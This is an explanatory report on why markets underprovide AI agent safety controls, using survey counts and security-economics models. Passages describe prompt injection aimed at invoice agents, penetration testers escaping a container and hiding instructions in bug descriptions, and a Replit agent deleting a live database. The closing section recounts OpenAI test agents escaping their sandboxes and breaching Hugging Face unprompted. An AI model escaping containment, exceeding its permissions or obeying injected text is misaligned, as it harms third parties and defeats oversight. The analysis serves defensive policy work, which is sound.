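# Why markets underprovide some AI agent safety controls, and who else can supply them

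## AI agents, their safety controls and the economics of security

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to choose and carry out actions through software tools with limited human involvement. While a chatbot can answer a question about an unpaid bill, an agent can find the invoice in a mailbox, enter it in the accounts and pay it. The software around the model, which developers call an agent framework or harness, connects the model to those tools, keeps its memory and enforces any limits on what it can do. An agent control is any technical measure that limits, checks, records or stops what an agent does.

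Some of these controls are built into finished products, and some are sold separately. Others exist only as optional parts of a framework or as code that each developer has to write. Technical difficulty partly explains these differences. Economists of information security, a field that took shape around 2000, offer another explanation: the people who could supply a control or switch it on are often not the ones who lose money when it is missing. Open-source projects, standards bodies, regulators, large purchasers and insurers may be able to fill any gaps this leaves.

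### An invoice on its way to the bank

Microsoft's accounting software Business Central includes an agent that handles supplier invoices. It watches a mailbox, extracts the amounts and supplier details from each PDF, matches the supplier against the company's records and prepares a draft for the accounts. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, it never posts an invoice without a person's explicit approval. An agent that can also make payments poses more risk. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) includes a warning that a company which gives an AI access to email, procurement, accounting and payment systems can combine decades of separate financial controls into one identity.

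Suppose a manufacturer runs an agent that handles invoices through to payment, and it receives a fraudulent one. Such invoices are common. Between 3 and 5 August 2026, Microsoft (2026) detected more than a million emails that impersonated company executives and asked accounts departments to transfer nearly $50,000. Each contained a fabricated invoice in the name of ServiceNow, a business-software company, and below it a forged conversation in which two executives discussed the purchase. The emails targeted people, but an agent reading the same mailbox would receive them too.

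The first control applied to the email is an *injection filter*, which is meant to catch prompt injection. Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction, such as a line of invisible type telling the agent to skip the usual checks. In October 2026, Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* listed an invoice-fraud campaign that added injections aimed at email agents. The August emails might well get past such a filter, because they worked by lying about a debt and contained no hidden command.

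An *identity check*, which establishes who is on the other end of a message or transaction, has a better chance. Here it compares the sender's address and bank account with the supplier's record. The August fraudsters had registered their imitation ServiceNow domain only three days before the campaign began. Identity checks also apply to the agent itself. Microsoft gives its invoice agent its own user identity, so an accountant can tell the agent's entries from a colleague's.

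Two controls then restrict what the agent can do with the message. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and systems the agent can reach, so that a malicious attachment opened inside it cannot spread to the payroll system. A *permission* determines which actions the agent may take on the things it can reach. For example, the manufacturer might let the agent read a supplier's bank details but not change them. The Australian Signals Directorate and American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that a system which checks permissions only at start-up can go on acting on an "allow" decision that no longer holds.

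The next control is the *approval gate*, where the agent must wait for a person to permit an action. Microsoft puts one before the creation of any new supplier and another before a draft becomes a purchase invoice. This control may determine whether the fake ServiceNow bill is paid, but it depends on the approver's judgment, and the forged conversation was meant to persuade the approver. If it succeeds, a *spending limit* can still block the payment. A cap of $10,000 per payment blocks a $50,000 transfer even if everyone believes the invoice is real. It does not block five invoices of $9,900 each, so a sensible manufacturer would add a daily cap.

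Once money has moved, the remaining controls mostly help repair the damage. The *audit log*, a lasting record of the agent's actions, lets an investigator reconstruct what happened. The *stop function* halts a task in progress or disables the agent. In Microsoft's product, users can halt tasks and administrators can disable the agent. *Rollback* returns a system to an earlier state. It works well for a mistaken ledger entry but badly for a bank transfer, because the recipient may already have moved the money.

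These nine controls depend on one another. The six agencies describe an imagined company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts to reduce friction. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, and then changes contracts and approves payments. The audit log records all of this as the work of a trusted agent, so nobody notices for some time. The log worked as designed but was of little use because the permissions were too broad. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which may not include paying suppliers.

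### Four ways a control reaches the user

The approval gates and activity timeline in Microsoft's agent are *built into a product*. Microsoft writes and tests them, and the customer gets them with the agent. An injection filter from a company such as Sublime Security is *sold separately*, so the buyer has to decide that it is worth having.

A *framework-level control* is a component that the developer must switch on, configure or complete. For example, a framework may include a function that pauses the agent before it uses a tool. The developer still has to decide which tools require a pause, build the screen where someone responds, and specify what happens if nobody does. A *do-it-yourself control* is one that the developer must build from scratch because the framework has no component for it. The manufacturer's daily payment cap could be a few dozen lines of code between the agent and the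 bank, written by one employee and maintained only until that employee leaves.

Any of the nine controls can be supplied through any of these routes, and a single deployment usually mixes them. Even Microsoft's fairly complete product leaves some work to the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use. For example, customers choose whether suppliers may write directly to the agent's mailbox. Microsoft points out that if suppliers may not, employees see every invoice first and can spot fraud before the agent handles it, but a company gets this useful safeguard only if someone there sets it up.

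The route determines who bears the cost. A product maker can spread the expense of an approval gate over thousands of customers, whereas deployers who each build their own gate must each bear the full expense, and they probably test it less. The six agencies already point to gaps in security tooling for agents and to immature standards, but listing gaps does not explain why they persist.

### How economists came to study security

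In May 2000 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson had dinner in California with the economist Hal Varian. Anderson (2012) recalls in *Security Economics* that he had long been puzzled why American banks spent less on security than British banks, even though they bore more of the liability for card fraud. Varian suggested the explanation was moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss.

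Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), often credited with starting the field, compares how four countries handled disputed cash-machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless, and fraud became widespread. American banks suffered much less fraud on smaller security budgets because they spent the money more effectively. A comparison of four countries cannot isolate the effect of liability from other differences between their banks, but it does show that the size of a security budget is a poor guide to how much protection it provides.

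Early in 2000, vandals took over computers on poorly protected university networks and used them to shut down Yahoo and other large websites. The attacks were a nuisance for the universities, but most of the cost fell on the websites. Varian (2000) discussed this case in the newspaper column *Managing Online Security Risks* and argued that universities would secure their networks better if they bore some liability for damage to third parties. Anderson's paper puts Varian's point about home users in dollars. Someone might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own computer but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop that computer from attacking Amazon.

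Others had been working towards the same idea. A National Research Council report had raised market failure in security as early as 1991, and the researcher Jean Camp proposed tradable pollution permits for insecure systems in 2000. Anderson's talk in December 2001 drew about 17 listeners. The first Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, which Anderson and Varian organised at Berkeley in June 2002, brought these people together. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) reviewed what was by then a substantial literature. It states the field's founding observation that systems are especially prone to fail when the person guarding them is not the person who suffers from the failure. It also claims that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does, a judgement based on cases rather than a count.

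The observation applies to agents with little change. A framework's developer loses nothing directly when a badly configured agent pays a fraudster, and the company that runs the agent may lose less than its trading partners. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) also argues that incentives in AI safety can have the same structure as those in information security.

### When a missing control counts as underprovided

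The rest of this discussion relies mainly on three terms from economics. An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. For instance, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that when a company's agent acts on a poisoned document, the loss may fall on the other firm in the deal. A *public good* is something people can use without paying and without leaving less for others. *Economics and Internet Security* (Moore and Anderson, 2011) applies the term to the overall level of security, which everybody shares while each party pays for its own defences. *Information asymmetry* means that one side of a transaction knows something the other cannot check, such as how many attacks an injection filter misses.

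A safety control is underprovided when one more unit of it would save society more than it costs. That unit could be requiring approval for another type of payment, or spending another week testing a filter. Applying this definition requires comparing the benefit to whoever pays for the control with the benefit to everyone.

Say the manufacturer considers a gate on every payment and on every message that gives out bank details. The gate would cost $40,000 a year in staff time and software but would reduce the company's own expected losses by only $30,000, so the company declines. But a hijacked agent could also send false payment instructions to the manufacturer's customers from a genuine company address, and the gate would reduce those customers' expected losses by $25,000. Nobody buys the gate, even though its total benefit of $55,000 exceeds its cost.

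The same comparison fits in one line. In the model set out in *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), *p* is the probability of a breach, *L* is the firm's loss from it, and *e* is the extra loss to outsiders as a fraction of the firm's own, so that expected damage to society is (1 + *e*)*pL*. A control that costs *c* and lowers the probability by Δ*p* is worth having for society, but not for the firm, when

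Δ*p* · *L* < *c* < (1 + *e*) · Δ*p* · *L*.

For the manufacturer *e* is about 0.83, and the $40,000 falls between the two limits. The inequality covers only externalities, however. A buyer who cannot tell a good filter from a useless one may refuse to pay even for a control whose benefits to that buyer alone would cover its cost, so underprovision can occur even when *e* is zero. Hardly anyone knows Δ*p*, either. Moore and Anderson consider a defender's uncertainty about where attacks will come to be as powerful an explanation of underinvestment as externalities.

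Some absent controls fail this test because they are not worth their cost. If the manufacturer's gate cost $70,000 a year, society would be better off without it, and a rule that a person must review every $15 invoice is probably not worth its cost either. Moore and Anderson describe a family of models in which the best outcome for society is often to limit the damage from an attack, for example with data backups, rather than pay to prevent it. For agents, this supports choosing cheap rollback over expensive filtering wherever the harm is reversible.

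Other controls are missing because *nobody has invented them*. Sublime Security promises to shut down injection attacks, but concedes on the same page that prompt injection has no complete technical solution. It recommends partial measures, such as separating privileges and requiring human confirmation for sensitive actions. Nobody can yet sell a filter that catches everything, so its absence is not evidence that the market for filters has failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes the argument that companies may have too little incentive to fund work on harms that fall on third parties. If that is right, the market undersupplies the research that might produce such a filter.

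Finally, a control may *exist and go unused*. Users of Microsoft's invoice agent can skip its automatic email verification step when they want faster processing. Anderson called the access controls in Windows NT, Microsoft's business operating system of the 1990s, often irrelevant because most applications ran with administrator privileges. Supplying more such controls would change nothing. Incentives can still explain the disuse. Anderson argued that compulsory security would have made life harder for the application developers Microsoft needed to attract. Today, an employee who skips a verification step saves a few minutes, while the employer or its customers carry the risk. Whether a control is on by default can therefore matter as much as whether it is available.

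## Which controls come built in and which are left to developers

Nobody has surveyed all nine controls across the whole market for AI agents, but several groups of researchers surveyed some of them in 2025 and 2026, and their figures are fairly consistent. Makers of finished agents usually build in some permissions, an approval gate and a way to stop the agent. They build in sandboxes and lasting logs less often. Companies that sell tools for building agents tend to offer controls as options. There are hardly any figures for spending limits and rollback.

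### How researchers counted

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used general-purpose agents. Twelve were chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Five operated a web browser, and 13 were enterprise platforms where businesses set up agents for tasks such as sales and customer support. The index records 45 fields of information for each agent, drawn from public documents, product demonstrations and correspondence with developers up to 31 December 2025. The researchers did not test whether any control worked.

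A company may have a control that it does not document, so Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they find no public information about a control, and "None" only when they have confirmed that it is absent. They found no public information for 135 of 240 safety fields. The gaps were largest for enterprise platforms, where 66% of fields had no public information, compared with 44% for chat applications. Enterprise vendors may tell paying customers things they do not publish, so they may have more controls than these figures suggest. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

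Documentation can also overstate an agent's controls. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports wide gaps between the documented security plans for OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, and what its code did. Independent tests could check whether controls work as documented, but Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents and documented tests for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, the developers of only four of the 13 most autonomous agents disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself, as distinct from the model inside it.

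Reading the code avoids some of these problems. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026) compared 70 publicly available agent projects from a list frozen on 23 March 2026. Wei found them by searching code-hosting sites for phrases such as "AI agent" and "vibe coding", following references in related work, and looking up each project's rivals and offshoots. Projects normally needed more than about 500 lines of code and some working software around the model to qualify. AI agents did much of the first reading under a fixed protocol, and people checked the evidence the agents found. A second human check of 15 projects matched the original coding on 94% of fields.

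The weakness of Wei's study is its sample. Of the 70 projects, 67 are open source and 64 are community-led, so the results are weak evidence about closed commercial products. Sixteen projects, nearly a quarter of the sample, are variants or relatives of OpenClaw and may share design choices, which makes the study's percentages less reliable than if all 70 projects were independent.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) is slightly later and covers more commercial software. It catalogued 21 production systems as of April 2026, using documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports. Many are coding agents, but the list also includes LangChain and CrewAI, frameworks that programmers use to build agents. Staufer and colleagues excluded these frameworks because they wanted products that work without software engineering.

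The only broad count of controls sold separately is a rough one from the Agent Security Index, an anonymous online directory that listed 102 tools on 20 November 2026. It labels 42 as open source and 28 as acquired or owned by a parent company. The directory's operators say they check every listing against the vendor's site, but this doesn't show whether a tool works, and the listings mark laboratory tests as pending. Some entries are easy to corroborate. For example, *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) also describes the filtering tools NeMo Guardrails and LlamaFirewall. The total is best taken as a sign of a sizeable market.

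All these figures go out of date quickly. In 2024 and 2025, developers released 24 of the 30 agents in the 2025 study or gave them major new abilities to act. Even a count from the spring of 2026 may be wrong about some products on sale that December.

### Finished agents and builder platforms

The clearest divide is between ready-made agents and platforms on which customers build their own. Staufer and colleagues found that consumer agents typically have guardrails built in, while builder platforms leave them to their users. "Guardrail" is a loose industry term for any measure that blocks harmful actions or output. In consumer agents, the most common guardrails were limits on what the agent's tools may do, documented for eight of the 30 agents, and defences against prompt injection, documented for seven. "Typically" may be an overstatement, because even if all eight are among the 17 chat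 and browser agents, they make up fewer than half.

Builder platforms such as Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit generally provide optional guardrail modules and publish little about always-on protections. Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms described ways to set up guardrails but no sandboxing or containment. Of all 30 agents, nine had no documented guardrails.

One practical reason for the divide is that the maker of a consumer agent chooses its tools and can set limits on them before release. The maker of a builder platform cannot know whether a customer's agent will sort support tickets or issue refunds, and a limit that suits one job would not work for the other. For example, customers of HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building sales and marketing agents, fill in templates and decide which actions need approval. Approval is required by default, but an agent that starts automatically,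 such as when a customer record changes, can run in the background without it. Breeze agents mostly work on a company's internal databases, which limits the harm they can do outside the company.

Programmers' frameworks leave even more to the user. Wang and colleagues found that developers using LangChain and CrewAI write the rules themselves in Python. LangChain has a function that pauses the agent until a person approves, edits or rejects an action.

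The divide has exceptions. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, is a consumer product, yet it works on its own once given a task, and Staufer and colleagues found no documented sandbox for it.

Some controls are also hard for customers to add, even if they want to. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two authorised attempts by IBM researchers to break into proprietary agent products in 2025. One target was a platform where users could design agents and give them custom tools. Its developers imposed few restrictions because they assumed that users would add safeguards before putting an agent to serious use. The testers found that code run by an agent could connect to any outside server, and that files persisted in storage between sessions, so one user might have been able to read another's data. Customers could have done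 little about these weaknesses because they were in the platform's own servers. Two tests are too few to show how common such gaps are.

### Sandboxes

Staufer and colleagues found documented sandboxing for nine of 30 agents, mostly developer tools and browser agents. Wei's figures for the 70 projects distinguish between kinds of isolation:

- 17% had none, so the agent's tools ran directly on the user's computer.
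- 45% ran tools as separate processes, which gives only partial separation.
- 31% used containers, which package a program with its own files and restrict its access to the network and the rest of the machine.
- 7% used WebAssembly, a format that lets developers grant a program specific abilities one at a time.

Only the last two groups, 38% of the projects, clearly had a sandbox. Putting the figure at 83% would be misleading, because a separate process may still be able to read most of the user's files.

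A container may not be enough either. The other product Eykholt and colleagues tested, an assistant that fixes bugs in software stored on GitHub, ran in a container and accepted only approved commands. The testers used little-known features of those commands to run their own code, opened a connection from the container to an outside server, and reached internal cloud storage that held copies of users' code. Under Wei's scheme, this product would probably count among the 31% with container isolation.

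Sandboxing defaults vary widely between products. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that Codex runs tasks in a sandbox by default, without access to the computer's files or network. When Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw in February 2026, it could run tools in containers, but its main session ran outside any sandbox unless the user changed the setting. Wang and colleagues found no sandbox in Aider, an open-source coding agent.

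How a sandbox is configured matters as much as having one. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during development work. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to a sandbox configuration that let the agent write to live systems.

The Agent Security Index has no category for sandboxes, but this does not show that nobody sells them. Developers can build one from general container software such as Docker, which security directories have little reason to list, but getting the details right takes expertise. Eykholt and colleagues ask researchers to provide hardened, ready-made sandboxes that a developer can add with a simple call, which suggests they found the existing options inadequate.

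### Permissions

Most products have some form of permissions. Wang and colleagues found that 16 of 21 production systems let people set boundaries, such as which folders or websites an agent may use, and that 14 let them write rules about its behaviour. In several cases, however, the rules are only instructions to the model. Users of Claude Code and of Cursor, another coding agent, can write instructions in a text file that the model reads at the start of a session. Nothing outside the model enforces them, so a successful prompt injection may override them. Claude Code also has a list of blocked commands and an operating-system sandbox, which work even if the model ignores its instructions. A count that includes both unenforced instructions and enforced limits overstates how firmly these agents are restricted.

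Hands-on testing turned up more specific gaps. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in late May and early June 2026:

- In ChatGPT's agent mode, they found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that the agent controls. The agent freely opened Gmail, which required permission in the ordinary chat mode.
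- In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, a user who had granted access to a folder could not withdraw it within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones kept it when the user reopened them.
- In the Claude chatbot, the setting "Needs approval" did not always produce a request for approval. An automatic reviewer sometimes allowed the action, and users could not turn this reviewer off without blocking the tool.

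The first of these is hard to reconcile with the documentation, since Staufer and colleagues had recorded a few months earlier that ChatGPT Agent requires approval for sensitive steps such as checkout. OpenAI may have changed the product in between, or the product may require approval for only a few steps that the testers did not reach. Either way, the testers could not set their own limits.

Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 permission systems, nearly all from academic papers. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it. Many made rules easy to write, based them on formal logic, or enforced them without relying on an AI model's judgement, but none fully achieved all three. Some of what is missing from commercial permissions therefore still needs to be invented, but vendors could already add a button that withdraws access to a folder.

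### Approval gates and stop functions

Approval gates are among the most widely supplied controls. Wang and colleagues found them in 15 of 21 production systems. That count includes LangChain, whose gate does nothing until a developer places it, so fewer than 15 had a gate that worked from the start.

Developers of finished agents differ in when they make the agent ask for approval. In Staufer and colleagues' sample, three command-line agents asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands. Four browser agents asked only at high-risk steps, such as logging in or paying. Wei classifies approval in the 70 projects as none, simple confirmation or approval under a written policy, but gives no percentages, so there is no comparable figure for open-source projects.

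Research prototypes have far fewer points of human review than products do. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reviewed 100 papers on agents for security work and found a point of human review in 13% of the systems, while 95% could run fully autonomously. The comparison is loose because prototypes rarely touch anyone's money or files, but it suggests that companies add human review when they turn prototypes into products.

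Users can often turn off an approval gate. Cursor and GitHub's command-line agent both have modes that skip all approvals, which can spare users from approving dozens of steps in one task. A team may also define approval so broadly that it no longer works as a control. The developers of the bug-fixing assistant told Eykholt and colleagues that a user who tagged a problem for the agent had consented to everything the agent then did. But the testers could hide malicious instructions in the problem's description, where that user would not see them.

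Stop functions are common as well. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four that can run autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some enterprise platforms, a customer can only stop all agents at once or withdraw a deployment entirely. The manufacturer could then halt a suspicious payment only by halting work on every other invoice too, which an employee might well hesitate to do.

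### Audit logs

The figures for logs are worse. In Wei's sample, 40% of projects kept no record of security events, 35% kept basic text logs, and 20% kept structured records of who did what and when. Only 5% protected the log against undetected changes. Someone investigating the fake ServiceNow invoice would want at least a structured record, which three-quarters of these projects could not provide.

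Of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' study, ten showed users a detailed trace of the agent's actions and six showed a summary of its reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. Some of the agents that showed detailed traces may not keep them, so fewer than ten may have audit logs. Public documents for many enterprise platforms do not make clear whether customers can monitor individual runs.

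Ordinary company logs do not fill the gap. The team that developed the bug-fixing assistant relied on its existing cloud monitoring, which had worked well for other applications. Eykholt and colleagues found that this monitoring did not flag their attack, because the agent's commands came from a trusted internal service. The existing systems recorded what happened on the computers, but the agent's own steps, such as its stated reason for running a command, were not always logged.

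Yet logging tools are not hard to obtain. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, includes a component that records the full context of every tool call, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture*. The Agent Security Index lists 13 products for audit and monitoring, and a basic log is among the easier controls to write. So a shortage of tools probably doesn't explain why 40% of the projects had no security log. Many are small community projects whose developers may never have needed one.

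### Injection filters and identity checks

Injection filters are the clearest case of a control sold separately. The Agent Security Index lists 17 filters and similar products, including at least two open-source projects that seem abandoned. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all offer filters as cloud services. Some filters come with a larger platform. For example, Toyoda and colleagues note that Microsoft Foundry, a service for building agents, can apply guardrails both when an agent calls a tool and when the tool responds. By contrast, Staufer and colleagues found documented injection defences in only seven of 30 finished agents.

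A filter may not check everything an agent does. A common arrangement is a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and inspects the requests that pass through it. Toyoda and colleagues point out that an agent can also run code that opens its own network connection, and requests sent that way never reach the gateway. A buyer therefore needs to know which of an agent's actions a filter covers as well as how many attacks it catches.

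Companies that deploy agents have more help with identity than outsiders who need to know whether they are dealing with one. A company that wants to give its agents their own accounts and credentials can choose from 16 products in the directory. For outsiders, Staufer and colleagues found that only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from. Seven of the 30 agents publish stable technical details by which a website can recognise them, and six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. None of these figures covers checks on suppliers, which would help most against the fake invoice.

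### Spending limits and rollback

Staufer and colleagues, Wei, and Wang and colleagues do not count how many systems have spending limits or rollback. The nearest figure for spending is the four browser agents that ask for approval before high-risk steps such as payments, but this does not limit spending, because a deceived user can approve any amount. The Agent Security Index describes a Fortinet security gateway that has a budget for each team, but these budgets may well cap the cost of using AI models rather than the payments an agent makes.

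Most deployers who want a payment cap probably write it themselves or set it outside the agent, for example through their bank. A hijacked agent cannot change a bank's limit, but that limit may be too coarse if the same account also pays wages and rent.

Whether rollback is readily available probably depends on the kind of work. Programmers already use version control, which keeps earlier copies of every file, so a coding agent's mistakes are often easy to undo. An agent that updates customer records or sends emails has no ready-made history like this. Wang and colleagues include one academic proposal for a sandbox that treats an agent's changes as a transaction, much as a database does, but they do not list rollback among the controls that production systems offer.

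### The usual route for each control

The routes below are judgements from these counts, and they are least certain for spending limits and rollback.

| Control | Usual route of supply | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Injection filter | Sold separately or included in a cloud platform; built into some consumer agents | 17 products in the Agent Security Index; documented defences in 7 of 30 agents (Staufer and colleagues) |
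| Identity check | Sold separately for a company's own agents; rarely built in for outsiders to verify | 16 products in the Agent Security Index; signed requests from 1 of 30 agents (Staufer and colleagues) |
| Sandbox | Built into some coding and browser agents; otherwise framework-level or do-it-yourself | Documented for 9 of 30 agents (Staufer and colleagues); containers or WebAssembly in 38% of 70 projects (Wei) |
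| Permission | Built into finished agents, with gaps; framework-level on builder platforms | Boundary settings in 16 of 21 systems (Wang and colleagues); access that users could not withdraw (Michael and Roesner) |
| Approval gate | Built into finished agents; framework-level elsewhere | Present in 15 of 21 systems, including frameworks (Wang and colleagues) |
| Spending limit | Probably do-it-yourself, or set at the bank | No count found |
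| Audit log | Framework-level or sold separately; unevenly built in | No security log in 40% of 70 projects (Wei); 13 products in the Agent Security Index |
| Stop function | Built in, though sometimes only for all agents at once | Documented for 20 of 30 agents (Staufer and colleagues) |
| Rollback | Probably do-it-yourself, except where version control provides it | No count found |

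## Harm that falls on other people

Surveys of agent products identify which controls are scarce, but not the causes. One possible cause is externalities, such as harm to a company's customers. The manufacturer could only buy the approval gate or not buy it, but for much security work a company chooses how much to do. It can test a filter for one week or ten, and define an agent's permissions loosely or in detail. Economists have a standard way to work out how much the company will do, and how far that is from the amount that would be best for everyone affected.

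### How much a company spends to protect itself

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two professors at the University of Maryland's business school, published the standard model in 2002. Let *v* be the probability of a breach if the company spends nothing on extra protection, *L* its loss from a breach, and *z* the amount it spends. Each additional euro lowers the probability by less than the one before. A simple formula with this property puts the probability of a breach at

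*v* / (α*z* + 1),

where α measures how effective the spending is. The company's total expected cost is the amount it spends plus the amount it still expects to lose, or *z* + *vL* / (α*z* + 1). This total is lowest when the last euro spent reduces the expected loss by exactly one euro:

α*vL* / (α*z* + 1)² = 1.

Solving this equation gives the best level of spending:

*z* = (√(α*vL*) − 1) / α.

Suppose a European company supplies parts to the manufacturer and runs an agent that can read its customers' orders and bank details. The probability of a breach is 0.2 before the supplier spends anything on security, and α is 0.0001 per euro, so the first €10,000 halves that probability. If a breach would cost the supplier €1 million, it should spend about €34,700, which lowers the probability to about 0.045.

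Suppose the same breach would also cost the supplier's customers €3 million. Replacing *L* with the full €4 million raises the best level of spending to about €79,400 and lowers the probability of a breach to about 2.2%. The extra €44,700 prevents nearly €90,000 of expected losses, but only about €22,400 of that saving goes to the supplier. Unless its customers pay for the difference or somebody else makes it count their losses, the supplier will spend only €34,700.

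The total loss in this example is four times the supplier's own loss, but the best level of spending only slightly more than doubles, because each extra euro prevents less loss than the one before. In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended their model to include harm outside the company. They found that counting this harm raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of outsiders' expected loss. For the supplier's customers that limit is about €221,000, nearly five times the best increase in this example, so a regulator should not treat the limit as a target.

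The formula also implies that the company's best choice is to spend nothing when *vL* is €10,000 or less. A small firm that would lose only €50,000 in a breach is exactly at this threshold, even if the breach would cost strangers €3 million. If it counted the strangers' losses along with its own, it would spend about €68,100. Some of the community projects that Wei found without security logs may be in a similar position, since a volunteer developer loses little when somebody else's agent misbehaves.

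These results depend on the formula for the breach probability. In the cases Gordon and Loeb examined, a company should never spend more than 37% of its expected loss, but other researchers have constructed plausible formulas that justify spending half or even all of it. A company would also need to know α, and few could estimate it for an injection filter. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why a gap exists than for measuring its size.

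### When protection depends on other companies

The company in Gordon and Loeb's model controls its own risk. Companies whose agents share systems or exchange messages have less control, because their safety also depends on what the others do. Anderson and Moore use a medieval city to illustrate three such situations, which they take from a model by Varian. In a war of attrition, the city's safety depends on the combined efforts of all its citizens. In a siege, where each family guards a stretch of wall, it depends on the laziest family. If two champions settle the dispute by single combat, it depends only on the city's best fighter.

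An injection filter that improves with every attack its users report is a case of *total effort*. In Varian's model, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free-ride, benefiting without contributing. A bank might therefore report attacks diligently while hundreds of small retailers report none. The filter still improves as more companies join, because a newcomer may have more to gain than any existing user.

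Permissions can be a *weakest link* problem. Suppose ten companies' agents use one ordering system. If one agent can change any order, an attacker who captures it can alter everybody's orders, however carefully the other nine are restricted. The company that benefits least from protection relative to its cost therefore sets the level for all ten, and the others gain nothing by exceeding it. Reliability also falls as the group grows. If each company has a 95% chance of setting its permissions correctly, the chance that all ten do so is about 60%.

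A sandbox that anyone may copy is a case of *best effort*, because only the best available design matters. One expert team could supply everyone, but each company may wait for another to pay that team. This may be partly why Eykholt and colleagues were still asking researchers in 2026 for hardened, ready-made sandboxes.

Whose effort matters most can change with how a control is deployed. If each company has to configure the sandbox itself and all of them share a system, the careless configuration matters more than the excellent design. Anderson and Moore advise software companies to hire more testers but fewer and better programmers, because testers' efforts add up, whereas one careless programmer can introduce a serious flaw. For agents, this suggests inviting many users to attack a shared filter and letting only a few careful people write the permission rules.

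### Two companies that each wait for the other

Dependence on others can also lead a company to refuse a control that it would otherwise buy. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal modeled this problem, and a game between the manufacturer and its parts supplier can illustrate it. The two companies' agents exchange orders and invoices, and a breach would cost either company $1 million. Without a control, each company has a 20% chance of a breach through its own agent. An unprotected partner adds a 10% chance of a breach through that partner. The control costs $190,000 and prevents breaches through a company's own agent, but not those that come through its partner. Each company can suffer the loss only once.

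| | Supplier buys the control | Supplier does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Manufacturer buys the control** | Each pays 190 | Manufacturer 290, supplier 200 |
| **Manufacturer does not** | Manufacturer 200, supplier 290 | Each expects to lose 280 |

If neither company buys, each expects to lose 200 through its own agent. Each also has an 80% chance of escaping that loss but remaining exposed to its partner, which adds an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 80. A company that buys alone pays 190 and still expects to lose 100 through its partner.

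Suppose the manufacturer knows that the supplier will buy the control. Buying then costs the manufacturer 190 and going without costs 200, so it buys too. If it knows the supplier will not buy, buying costs 290 and going without costs 280, so it goes without. The game therefore has two equilibria, outcomes that neither company would leave on its own: either both companies buy or neither does. They may end up with neither buying, even though each would save 90 if both bought.

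A subsidy slightly above 10 for one company could be enough to get both to buy. That company would find buying worthwhile even if its partner were unprotected, and the partner would then buy without a subsidy. This works only in the narrow range of prices between 180 and 200. Below 180, each company buys regardless of what the other does. Between 200 and 280, neither buys without help, although both would be better off if both did. At a price of 240, each could save 40 by joining a binding agreement that both buy, but a small subsidy to one would not lead the other to buy.

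Other people's protection can also make a person less careful. Anderson and Moore mention parents who don't vaccinate their child because enough other children have been vaccinated. The effect depends on whether other people's protection makes one's own more useful or less necessary.

Identity checks have a related problem. A signed request is useful only if websites verify the signature, and websites have little reason to do so while hardly any agents sign. Anderson and Moore describe how two older security protocols, SSH and IPsec, overcame this problem by giving a company benefits inside its own network, even before others adopted them. Agent signatures might spread the same way if companies first used them to tell their own agents apart.

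### When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. Agents running on those models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack it.

Hugging Face suffered the main harm. Constantin reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The harm also spread to people who had no dealings with the agents or OpenAI's tests. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) that the agents reached five datasets belonging to Hugging Face's customers. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging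 Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but it advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity. For each user, these steps were a small nuisance, much like that of a hijacked university computer in 2000.

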